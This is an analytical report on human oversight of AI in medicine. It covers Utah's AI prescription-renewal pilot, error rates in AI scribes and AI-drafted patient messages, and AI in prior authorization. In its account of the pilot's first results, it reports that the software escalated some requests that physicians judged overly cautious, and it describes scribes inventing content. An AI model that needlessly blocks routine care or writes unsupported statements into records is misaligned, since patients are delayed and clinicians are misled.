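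The agreement also has no rule that automatically restores full review after an error. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason, and it can demand a plan if Doctronic fails to meet its obligations. These are strong powers, but after an incident, officials would have to decide whether it was serious enough to justify using them.

Utah set more specific requirements for companies that came later. Legion Health, whose software renews psychiatric drugs, must reach more than 98% agreement with physicians on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. For pilots in which AI also diagnoses and treats a few conditions, the state requires at least 95% agreement and no missed "hard stops" (cases the software must not handle itself). If a severe adverse event occurs in one of those pilots, it must immediately return to full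 physician review.

Legion's first pass mark allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests. Software that physicians would disagree with 1% of the time in the long run has an 89% chance of passing, compared with 13% if they would disagree 3% of the time. So even 250 reviews can screen out a mediocre system, provided the state sets the pass mark in advance and the reviewers are careful.

### The first results

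In May 2026 the state published results from the pilot's first five months. Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

| Software's decision | Physicians' view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First physician agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First wanted more information, second agreed with the software | 43 |
| Renew | Neither agreed | 22 |
| Escalate | Escalation was appropriate | 193 |
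| Escalate | Escalation was overly cautious | 87 |

The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations, and at least one of two physicians agreed with 97%. Physicians considered 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

The published accounts don't give the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare mentions only a small sample. The 95% confidence interval for the 91% figure would be about 85% to 95% with 200 requests, and about 89% to 93% with 1,000. The pilot was still in phase one, but it could already have handled 250 or more patients, because the state changed the test and must also approve each move to a new phase.

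TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the 9% of cases where the first physician did not agree, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. In phase one, the physician can ask for it before the patient gets the drug, but in phase two the drug could already be on its way.

Unnecessary escalations waste time but seldom endanger anyone. The state welcomed the caution and said it was in no rush to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. If it did, the earlier agreement rates would not cover the additional renewals, so physicians would need to review those separately.

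### Agreement by either of two physicians

The 97% figure is higher partly because a second physician reviewed only the recommendations that the first had not accepted. The second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse, because nobody rechecked the 91% of recommendations that the first physician had approved.

Suppose the second physician had read every recommendation and had also objected to 9% of them. Both physicians objected to only 3%, so the second would have objected to another 6% that the first had approved. Both would then have agreed with the software in 85% of cases. The same reviews could yield an agreement rate of 85%, 91% or 97%, depending on how objections are counted.

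The choice could decide whether a system passes. If Utah applied the 95% standard from its diagnosis and treatment pilots, Doctronic would fail with 91% agreement but pass with 97%. Both figures are below Legion's 98%, although the companies may define agreement differently.

A second opinion is still reasonable because the first physician may be too cautious. For a fair comparison, the second physician should also read a random sample of the approved cases without knowing what the first decided.

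The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other, but gives no figures or method. This result would be reassuring if two physicians had independently judged the same randomly chosen cases before seeing the software's recommendation. Even then, the physicians may disagree mostly about harmless details, while the software may make rarer but more dangerous mistakes.

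The reviewers also judged each renewal from the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, or the patient forgot to mention one, the physician could approve the renewal for the same reason the software did. Checks of hospital orders can miss errors in the same way.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews. They may have been careful and honest, but their employer wants the software to advance, and nobody has published what share of the software's errors they caught. Outside physicians would have less reason to be lenient. The state could also measure how many errors reviewers catch by submitting fictitious requests, as a hospital could to test its pharmacists.

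### What 250 patients without serious harm would show

About three months after the launch, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as ranging from none to minor-to-moderate. An outside security test found weaknesses, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

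Even if 250 patients had used the software with no physician involved and none had come to serious harm, the risk of serious harm could still be as high as 1.2%, by the same calculation as for clean reviews. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no serious harm among 250 patients would be 78%.

In phase one, physicians had to approve every renewal. If they stopped all the dangerous ones, even a dangerous system would have a clean record. The absence of serious harm is therefore evidence about the software and the physicians together, and is little help in predicting what would happen in phase two. The physicians' corrections are more informative, particularly if independent reviewers rate how much harm each one prevented.

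The record also depends on someone reporting the harm. Doctronic must tell the state about adverse outcomes it learns of, but a patient who goes to a hospital with internal bleeding may never contact the company. Hospital and pharmacy records would give a better count. The state would need to compare patients whose prescriptions the AI renewed with similar patients whose own doctors renewed the same drugs, because some patients on blood thinners bleed no matter who renews the prescription.

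### The medical board's objections

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live. It argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. It warned that without this reassessment, patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

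The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials said that physicians were reviewing every renewal, that medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety before phase two. They also noted that the board's role was advisory and invited it to examine the pilot's data.

The reply is a good argument against an emergency suspension, since a physician was still approving each prescription. It is a much weaker answer to the board's concern about later phases, in which nobody would reassess the patient before the renewal took effect. Without a pass mark, the board also could not tell what "consistent safety" would mean.

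The board compared the software with an ideal renewal. State officials point out in their May memorandum that a covering clinician often approves refill requests from a queue with little review of recent tests. If that is the usual practice, the software's questions may be more thorough. Neither side has directly compared the software with these clinician approvals.

Doctronic's founders argue that the greatest risk is leaving things as they are. In Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*, they cite 125,000 deaths a year in the United States from people not taking their medication. Some patients do run out because they cannot get a timely renewal, so delay does harm. But the figure covers every reason for missing a drug, including expense and side effects, so it is weak evidence of how many deaths faster renewals would prevent. Three months into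 the pilot, the state had no robust evidence of benefits.

The dispute has since become less heated. By August, the state and the board had set up a joint working group.

### Access to full medical records

Another dispute concerns the patient information available to the software. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received. A full medical record could also show that the patient's kidney function has declined, that another doctor has stopped the drug, or that a patient on an antidepressant has since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder.

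In the May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered three options:

- Require Doctronic to retrieve the patient's record or provide a free video visit before any AI renewal.
- Recommend one of these on the patient's first or second visit to the service, and record the reason if the patient declines.
- Leave the pilot as it was.

The Office recommended the second option. It argued that a strict requirement could exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. Other services also renew drugs with limited information. For example, Utah pharmacists can give an emergency refill based on the pharmacy's own records when a prescription has run out.

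The comparison with pharmacists is only partly convincing, because an emergency refill covers a short gap, while Doctronic's patients can use the service repeatedly for long-term illness. According to the memorandum itself, a patient's history matters most in long-term treatment.

The Office also argued that records would improve safety only modestly, because the drug list already excluded drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memorandum it proposed requiring recent blood tests for apixaban, rivaroxaban, clopidogrel and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which were all on the list. The pilot's results weaken the argument further, since physicians cited missing information, such as laboratory results, as their reason for not accepting 9% of the recommended renewals.

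The proposed rules for individual drugs are more persuasive. Patients taking apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel to prevent blood clots would answer questions before each renewal about bleeding, possible signs of bleeding in the brain, recently started drugs that interact, such as aspirin, and recent or planned invasive procedures. Any "yes" would send the request to a physician. These patients would also see a physician after about 90 days, and a physician would review their treatment twice a year after that. The software could not renew short courses of steroids by itself. The Office also recommended removing flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug, and the state has since removed it and butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

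Patients who agree to share their records could help measure how much the records matter. A physician would decide on each renewal first from the software's information alone, then again with the full record. If the record changed 5 of 200 decisions, the best estimate would be one change in every 40 renewals. The state could weigh that rate against the number of patients who gave up because of the extra step, separately for each group of drugs.

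### The FDA's position

Utah can waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law technically does not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signaled it does not plan to intervene. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the agency declined to comment on the pilot and considered it outside its regulatory authority.

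The FDA has therefore neither approved the software nor ruled that it is exempt from device law. Its status under that law will matter more if the pilot reaches phase two, when the software would act before any physician reviewed its recommendation. The FDA's restraint in Utah does not give hospitals in other states permission to run a similar system, and they would still need to comply with their own states' prescribing laws.

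### Status at the end of 2026

In August, physicians were still reviewing every renewal before release. The state had started an independent review of Doctronic's data, but no results appear to be public.

Utah nevertheless expanded its wider program. In October it approved three more health AI pilots, which could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). The pilots cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth, and the state announced outside evaluators alongside them (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). Two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also joined the program (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

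Doctronic's 12-month term was due to end in late October 2026. The agreement allows an extension of up to 12 months, but on October 24 the state's website still described any continuation as the Office's decision. By early December, there was no public sign of an extension, a shutdown or a move to phase two.

Two documents could provide the missing number of cases. If the agreement expired, Doctronic had to send the state a written report within 30 days that covered any harm to patients. The Office also had to report its findings on all its pilots to the legislature before November 30.

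## Notes and patient messages drafted by AI

Physicians in Utah's pilot only had to decide whether to renew the drug in each request. But a doctor who signs an AI-drafted note or message has to check every statement in it and notice what is missing. When researchers planted serious errors in drafted messages, doctors missed two-thirds of them.

### Two kinds of draft

An AI scribe listens to a visit and drafts the doctor's note, which the doctor should read, correct and sign. Other software drafts a reply to each message that patients send through the patient portal, their clinic's secure site. The doctor can edit the draft, send it unchanged or write a new reply.

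A doctor who signs a visit note was in the room and can compare the draft with what they remember, but a doctor who answers a message may know little about the patient beyond what the patient wrote.

At a large New York health system, 75 clinicians used 19.4% of AI-drafted replies to patient messages, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so staff had more to read.

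### Error rates in AI-written notes

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor et al., 2026) reports that, in a pilot at the University of California, Davis, 5.3% of notes contained an error that posed a serious or imminent risk, and doctors left 14.9% of notes unedited. These percentages come from different sets of notes and are easy to misread together.

In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. They rated 356 of the drafts, and 19 (5.3%) contained at least one error they considered a serious or imminent risk if left uncorrected. In these cases, the software incorrectly wrote that a patient had diabetes, recorded the wrong dose of a drug, or left out a CT scan that the doctor had discussed. Milder errors were more common. Overall, 18% of the rated drafts omitted something the doctor would have included, and 11.5%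 contained something nobody had said.

The 14.9% comes from 960 notes for which the vendor could supply editing data, of which doctors left 143 unchanged. If serious errors were as common in unedited notes as in the rest, about 0.8% of all notes, or 60 of the 7,545, contained a serious error and entered the record unedited. The true number could be lower, because doctors are more likely to edit a bad draft.

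A physician may have read a note without editing it. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated but left a far smaller share untouched, so much of their editing was probably stylistic. The average share of words each physician changed ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

The physicians were also rating notes from their own visits, so the 5.3% leaves out any serious errors they overlooked. For *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) searched the notes for errors much more thoroughly. They ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes in June and August 2026. AI models listed possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, then tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. A physician on the team upheld 20 of 21 surviving errors in a blind check, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 errors in another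 sample.

The rate depends heavily on what counts as an error. When reviewers rechecked a fifth of the notes under the strict rule, 28% had an error. When a model counted anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, 97% did. So a hospital can't compare two vendors' error rates unless both used the same rule. The scribes also had no access to patient records, which would normally supply names and dates. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the rate from 31.3% to 24.8%.

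Doctors' own notes contain errors too. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study in which reviewers found made-up content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of doctors' notes from the same visits. Healthcare Dive reports on a study in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* in which graders scored notes from 11 AI scribes below those of 18 clinicians in all ten areas of quality. According to TechTarget, the scribes were also less consistent than the clinicians when there was background noise, people wore masks, or speakers were not native English speakers. Hospitals that spot-check notes should sample more from such visits.

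Randomized trials of AI scribes have mostly measured time and burnout. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), 238 doctors used one of two products or neither. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with having no scribe, while Microsoft's DAX Copilot made no significant difference. Doctors who used either product reported clinically significant inaccuracies "occasionally". The researchers recorded one mild adverse event in about 15,000 visits with a scribe, but they relied on surveys and did not audit the notes, so this is weak evidence that harm is rare. A Wisconsin trial found that a scribe reduced clinicians' exhaustion and that the software's performance did not drift, according to Consultant360.

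### How many errors doctors catch

The best evidence on catch rates comes from a 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore and Washington area each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to fictitious patients. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelled drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccines
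- a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 doctors missed an average of 66.6% of the four faulty drafts they reviewed. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft without changing a word. Only one doctor corrected all four. Even so, 90% of the doctors considered the drafts trustworthy.

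For each faulty draft, at least a fifth of the doctors edited the text but left the error in. A hospital that treats edits as a sign of careful review would wrongly conclude that those doctors had checked the drafts carefully.

The catch rate could be higher in a real clinic, where doctors may read more carefully because a patient could come to harm. It could be lower if errors are rarer there than in the simulation, where more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty, because it is harder to stay alert when errors are rare. The estimate is also imprecise, since 20 doctors each had four errors to catch, which gives only 80 chances. A range of roughly 24% to 45% would fit the data, even before allowing for differences between doctors.

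More time helps reviewers find omissions, though perhaps less than one would hope. In *CARE*, Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians compare AI summaries with the original text and mark anything important that was missing. Without help from software, they took about 11 minutes per document and found 50.4% of the omissions. Individually, they found 70%, 63% and 20%. All three were co-authors who knew they were looking for omissions, so a busy doctor might do worse. However, an AI model produced the answer key, and some of the omissions they missed may have been unimportant.

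Training does not seem to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomized trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three of the cases. About 70% of the doctors consulted the suggestions, according to NEJM Clinician.

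Doctors who were offered faulty suggestions scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for doctors who weren't. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors affected scores only on the three cases with faulty suggestions, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the effect of the errors.

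### Hurried review of every draft or careful review of a tenth

Suppose AI scribes draft 10,000 notes a month and 500 of them contain a serious error, which is close to the UC Davis rate. Doctors could spend one minute on every note and catch a third of the errors, as in the simulation with messages. Nobody has measured the catch rate for visit notes, and it could well be different. In the same total time, doctors could spend ten minutes on each of 1,000 notes and catch 70% of the errors in them, as the best reader in the Bedi study did.

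| | Hurried review of all 10,000 | Careful review of a random 1,000 | Careful review of the riskiest 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading time | 167 hours | 167 hours | 167 hours |
| Serious errors in the notes they read | 500 | 50 | 300 |
| Catch rate | 33% | 70% | 70% |
| Errors caught | 167 | 35 | 210 |
| Escaped errors | 333 | 465 | 290 |

The last column assumes that the hospital can pick out a tenth of notes containing 60% of the serious errors. Careful sampling leaves fewer escaped errors than hurried review of everything when

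share of all errors in the sample × careful catch rate > hurried catch rate.

Carefully checking a random tenth of the notes would catch more errors than hurried review of all of them only if hurried doctors catch less than 7% of errors, which is possible where doctors sign without reading. If hurried doctors catch a third of errors, a random sample would have to cover 48% of the notes to match them, and checking it would take almost five times as long as the hurried review. In that case, checking only the riskiest tenth would do better than hurried review if that tenth contained more than 48% of the serious errors, but a hospital would have to show that it could predict errors that well.

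### Better software for later patients

Careful sampling could still let through fewer errors in the long run if it leads to better software. In the example, reviewing a random tenth lets through 132 more errors a month than hurried review. If the careful readers find a fault that causes half of the serious errors and the vendor fixes it, escaped errors fall from 465 to about 233 a month. That is 100 fewer than hurried review would let through without the fix. If the fix takes three months, about 400 extra errors will have escaped by then, and the hospital will need four more months to make up for them. A fix that removed less than 28% of the errors would never make up for them.

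Hurried review could lead to the same fix, since it catches 167 errors a month instead of 35. But if doctors correct a draft without recording what was wrong, nobody learns from the correction. Hurried readers may also miss the same subtle fault every time.

The obvious objection is that the harm falls on the patients whose notes nobody reads. In the first month, 450 of the 500 serious errors are in unread notes, and some of those patients will never return to benefit from the improved software. Withdrawing a check from them to help later patients is hard to justify when the hospital can improve the software without doing so.

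The hospital could keep the quick review of every draft and add a careful review of a small sample. Reading 200 signed notes a month, at ten minutes each, would take 33 hours and find about five serious errors that the signing doctors had missed. A year of this would find about 56 errors, enough to reveal the most common faults. If the readers also compared each signed note with its original draft, the hospital could estimate what share of the drafts' errors its doctors catch.

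### Which content needs a reader

Notes and messages mix trivial and dangerous content, so a hospital can set the level of review by passage or by type of message. These are rough judgments:

| Content | Example of a serious error | Reasonable level of review |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment logistics | Wrong date for an urgent scan | Sample, if software checks each date and place against the booking |
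| Normal-result messages | Telling a patient that all is well when a value has fallen sharply | Sample, if fixed rules confirm that every value is normal and stable |
| Medication lists | Wrong drug or dose | Every entry that is new or changed |
| Allergies | An allergy that the draft omits or invents | Every statement about allergies |
| Advice on symptoms | Reassuring a patient who needs emergency care | Every message, before it goes out |

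Medication lists and allergies deserve full review because scribes often get them wrong. Errors in them were the largest group Fox and colleagues found, accounting for 111 of 618 findings, although some were the same error counted more than once. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible, and the scribe recorded an aspirin allergy. If the patient was having a heart attack, that entry could have led a doctor to withhold aspirin. In another note, the scribe wrote cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth, instead of Cetraben, a skin cream.

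Advice on symptoms is risky partly because doctors review it badly. Fifteen of the 20 doctors in the simulation missed the child's diabetic ketoacidosis.

Evidence from real messages suggests that clinicians reject bad drafts more reliably than they spot subtle errors. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) used an AI checker on 1,570 drafts at Stanford. The checker found 0.27 errors per draft in those clinicians used and 0.69 in those they discarded. But failures to direct a patient to more urgent care were relatively more common in the drafts they used. Clinicians used only 132 of the drafts, so this last difference is based on very few cases.

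The hospital should sort messages by what the patient wrote. A patient who asks to move an appointment may add that one calf is swollen, which can be a sign of a blood clot. If the software classifies the message as scheduling and drafts a correct reply about the appointment, staff may not notice the mention of swelling. Reviewing a random sample of the messages classified as low-risk would show how often this happens.

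### Remedies for weak review

Hospitals could test doctors with planted errors, as they could test pharmacists. If 50 doctors each receive two faulty drafts a month for fictitious patients and together catch 33 of the 100, their overall catch rate is probably between 25% and 43%. That estimate is precise enough to detect a large drop in attention, but two drafts a month are far too few to judge any one doctor. Doctors might also read more carefully if they knew some drafts were tests, though Biro and colleagues did not measure that.

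Planting errors in visit notes is harder, because a doctor would notice a note about a visit that never happened. The hospital would have to alter a real draft, and the software would have to restore the correct text before the note entered the record.

Another option is to highlight suspicious passages. In the Bedi study, clinicians did half of their reviews with highlights on statements that might be unsupported and on source text that the summary might have left out. With highlighting, either the clinician or the software identified 79.0% of omissions, compared with 50.4% without it, and the reviews took no longer.

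However, that figure counts an omission as found if the software highlighted it, even if the clinician ignored the mark. The clinicians themselves found 60.3% of omissions with highlighting and 50.4% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Highlighting also did not measurably improve the edited summaries, which had about the same reduction in omissions with and without it.

Highlighting works badly if people disagree about what matters. *OmitEHR* (2026) tested software that looks for omissions in AI-written hospital summaries. Of the software's 250 highest-ranked suggestions, 56.4% were meaningful omissions according to at least one of two clinicians, but only 28.4% according to both.

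A hospital that keeps the recording or transcript of a visit can have a second AI model compare it with the note. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting single errors into otherwise clean notes. On a measure where 50% is chance, the models scored 79% to 94% at telling clean notes from those with added or altered content. They scored only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing, which leaves no statement to check against the transcript.

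The models did better when the researchers had them list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The more sensitive of two versions flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the clean notes. If all 500 serious errors in the earlier example were omissions, this version would flag about 185 of those notes and 589 clean ones, so about one flag in four would be right. The other version had fewer false alarms but caught 24.6% of the notes with an omission.

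Together with a doctor who catches a third of errors, the more sensitive version of the software could raise the combined catch rate to about 58%. This assumes the doctor and the software miss different errors and the doctor acts on every correct flag. But three in four flags are false, and the record of medication warnings makes it doubtful that doctors would act on every correct one. The alarm thresholds also did not carry over to notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would need to recalibrate them. Checking a note against a recording cannot reveal an allergy that the patient forgot to mention.

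Patient messages have no recording to check a draft against, but software can compare the draft with earlier replies. When Chen and colleagues gave their checker up to five similar messages with the clinicians' answers, it matched 58% of a physician's error labels, up from 29%. However, only 44% of the checker's own labels were right, and the test used just 100 messages and one physician.

### The dispute over clinician sign-off

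One argument for sign-off is that a doctor who was at the visit can notice when the note describes an examination that never took place, while a distant auditor would need the recording. A named signer also has a reason to read the draft and can answer questions about it later. In the earlier example, catching even one-third of serious errors keeps 167 a month out of the record. Regulators also rely on this check. According to *One note in three*, a scribe that summarizes a visit does not count as a medical device in Great Britain as long as a clinician reviews the summary.

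*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) argues that having doctors review AI output shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors and cannot serve as a failsafe. In its example, an endocrinologist judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it and the AI was right, the patient may be treated late and the doctor may be liable.

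When AI drafts a note or patient message, the doctor can be blamed for an error that most colleagues would also have missed. That seems unfair, and it may also be bad for safety, because a vendor that can treat every uncorrected error as the doctor's failure has less reason to find and fix the fault in its software.

The evidence shows that a signature alone is no reason to consider a draft safe, but it does not support the claim that sign-off adds no safety. Hospitals can keep the signature and still hold vendors responsible for how often their drafts are wrong. Fox and colleagues report that NHS England already tells organizations that adopt AI scribes to obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions and to audit the notes regularly. A US hospital could write the same requirements into its contract, along with the rule for counting errors.

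Careful sign-off may also take more time than the software saves. For a doctor who spends five minutes on each note, the 9.5% saving with Nabla would be less than 30 seconds. If catching more errors took an extra minute of reading per note, the doctor would spend longer on each note than without the scribe.

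## Prior authorization, billing codes and scheduling

Hospitals also use visit notes to support requests to insurers and billing codes, so an error a doctor misses in a note can spread to both. Some hospitals are quicker to loosen supervision of this administrative work than of clinical work. Yale New Haven Health keeps a person involved whenever it uses a clinical decision tool but will let administrative AI run on its own, with periodic audits, once it exceeds set benchmarks, according to Awesome Capital's *Kill switches, guardrails* (2026).

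The label "administrative" is a poor guide to how much harm an error can do. These are rough judgments:

| Error | Who is harmed | When it shows | Can staff undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer wrongly refuses a treatment | Patient | Days if someone objects, otherwise perhaps never | The refusal, but not the delay |
| Insurer wrongly approves a treatment | Insurer, and a patient who has a needless procedure | Months, if at all | The payment, but not the procedure |
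| Billing code too high | Insurer, and a patient who pays a share | Months to years | Yes, by refund |
| Billing code too low | Hospital | Often never | Yes, until the deadline for corrections |
| Operation booked for too short a time | Later patients and staff | Same day | No, but the harm is usually minor |
| Two patients booked into one slot | Whoever has to wait | Same day | No |
| Patient sent home too soon | Patient | Days | Partly, by readmission |

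### Automatic approval and automatic denial

Prior authorization is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. The hospital sends a request with supporting records, and the insurer compares them with its coverage rules. The review can steer patients away from unnecessary treatment and save money, but it can also delay necessary care and create paperwork, as the USC Schaeffer Center explains.

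An insurer can safely let software approve many requests. A clinician who has examined the patient has already recommended the treatment, so a wrong approval mostly wastes money. The insurer can check a sample of approvals afterwards and tighten its rules if too many were wrong. A wrong denial overrules that clinician, and the patient may go without treatment while the appeal is pending, so an insurer relying on spot-checks would find the error only after the harm had begun.

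Suppose an insurer receives 10,000 requests a month. Software approves 8,500 and sends the other 1,500 to clinicians, who approve or refuse them. The clinicians' workload falls by 85%, and the software never refuses a request. If reviewers then check 300 of the software's approvals at random and find none that broke the rules, the insurer can be fairly confident that no more than 85 of the 8,500 (1%) were wrong.

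A hospital that uses AI to prepare its prior authorization requests should sample the approved requests as well as the refused ones. If the AI leaves out a test result, the insurer may refuse the request, and staff will find out within days. But if the AI writes that a patient tried physical therapy when they did not, the insurer may approve a treatment it should not cover, and nobody will have a reason to check the request again.

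### Laws that reserve denials for clinicians

Several states have written this difference into law by restricting automated denials while leaving insurers free to automate approvals. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional deny, delay or modify care on the grounds that it is not medically necessary. Insurers may still use AI, but it must consider the patient's own history and cannot rely only on data about groups. Texas went further in September 2025 with SB 815, which bars an automated system from making such a denial "wholly or partly". Arizona's HB 2175, in effect since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial personally and use independent judgment.

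State insurance laws generally do not cover employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and these employers insure most Americans who get coverage through work. Medicare Advantage, the version of Medicare that private insurers run, follows federal rules, which also require a qualified clinician to review medical-necessity denials. Since January 2026, federal rules have also required most public-sector plans to decide urgent requests within 72 hours and all others within seven days (Undark, 2026).

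A clinician's signature does not prove that they considered the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. The requests were for care that patients had already received, but the same thing could happen with prior authorization. In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) link reports of blanket AI-assisted denials to lawsuits and congressional investigations, and call for more transparency about how these tools reach decisions.

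Regulators could ask insurers how often clinicians reverse the denials that software recommends. A rate near zero, like a lack of edits to AI drafts, could mean that the software is usually right or that clinicians aren't checking it. Insurers could therefore also test clinicians with fictitious requests that clearly meet the coverage rules but come with a recommendation to deny.

### Why the overturn rate is not the error rate

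People often use appeals to judge how many denials are wrong. In a June 2026 letter (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026), members of Congress cited a 2018 report by the inspector general of the US health department, which found that 75% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage were overturned. They also cited a 2026 report that put the figure at 95% for care after a hospital stay, such as in a nursing home. The 75% applies only to the roughly 1% of denials that were appealed.

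Patients and doctors are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, so the appealed denials are not typical. KFF, a health policy research group, found that people appealed about 11.5% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2024 and won about 81% of those appeals. Here is how 1,000 denials could produce those figures:

| | Appealed | Not appealed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong denials | 93 | 37 | 130 |
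| Correct denials | 22 | 848 | 870 |
| Total | 115 | 885 | 1,000 |

If every appeal reaches the right result, insurers overturn 81% of the appealed denials (93 of 115), even though only 13% of all denials are wrong. The appeals data alone would fit any overall error rate from 9%, if all 885 unappealed denials were correct, to 98%, if all of them were wrong.

The 13% in this example is close to the best available estimate. For a 2022 report, the inspector general's reviewers examined a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials by 15 large Medicare Advantage insurers and found that 13% of the denied requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. With a sample of that size, the true figure was probably between about 9% and 18%.

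An overturned denial also does not always mean the first reviewer made a mistake, because doctors often send better records with the appeal. If most of a hospital's successful appeals add a document missing from the original request, the software that prepared the request may be at fault.

A 13% error rate is still serious, because private Medicare plans denied about 4.1 million requests in 2024 and the same rate would mean more than 500,000 wrong denials. Insurers and regulators should review a random sample of denials that nobody appealed, since patients who are very ill or don't know their rights may be the least likely to appeal.

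### Medicare's WISeR program

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, seldom required prior authorization until January 2026. Under a six-year pilot called WISeR, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington now need advance approval for 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. A doctor can skip the request, but then a contractor reviews the bill before Medicare pays it, according to CMS.

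Private technology companies do the reviews, and CMS encourages them to use AI, but a clinician must review every denial. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* explains that the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when a request does not lead to a paid claim. They lose the payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* summarizes the first study of the program's effects, published in *JAMA* in October. Researchers compared the six states with the rest of the country from two years before the launch to six months after it. Steroid injections fell by 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%. Use of services that CMS had planned to include but left out did not decline, so the program probably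 caused the drop.

The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, while the reduction in the other services went from 21% to 18%. Doctors may have learned what the reviewers wanted, or the contractors may have fixed their early problems. In either case, some of the early reduction probably came from delay and confusion rather than from reviewers identifying wasteful care. The study could not determine whether the patients who went without these services had needed them.

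Approval figures from Texas suggest that the human check matters. Reviewers initially approved about 62% of requests, and the rate rose to 84% after physicians looked at the rest, according to Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that had failed the initial review. Some of these may have lacked only a document that the requesting doctor later supplied. Even so, software that automatically denied every request that failed the initial review would have refused more than twice as many requests.

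The final rate was still below that of Medicare Advantage plans, which approved more than 92% of requests in 2024. A CMS official quoted in PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* expected such differences early in the program. WISeR covers services that CMS chose because it suspected waste, so a lower approval rate does not by itself show that the reviewers were too strict.

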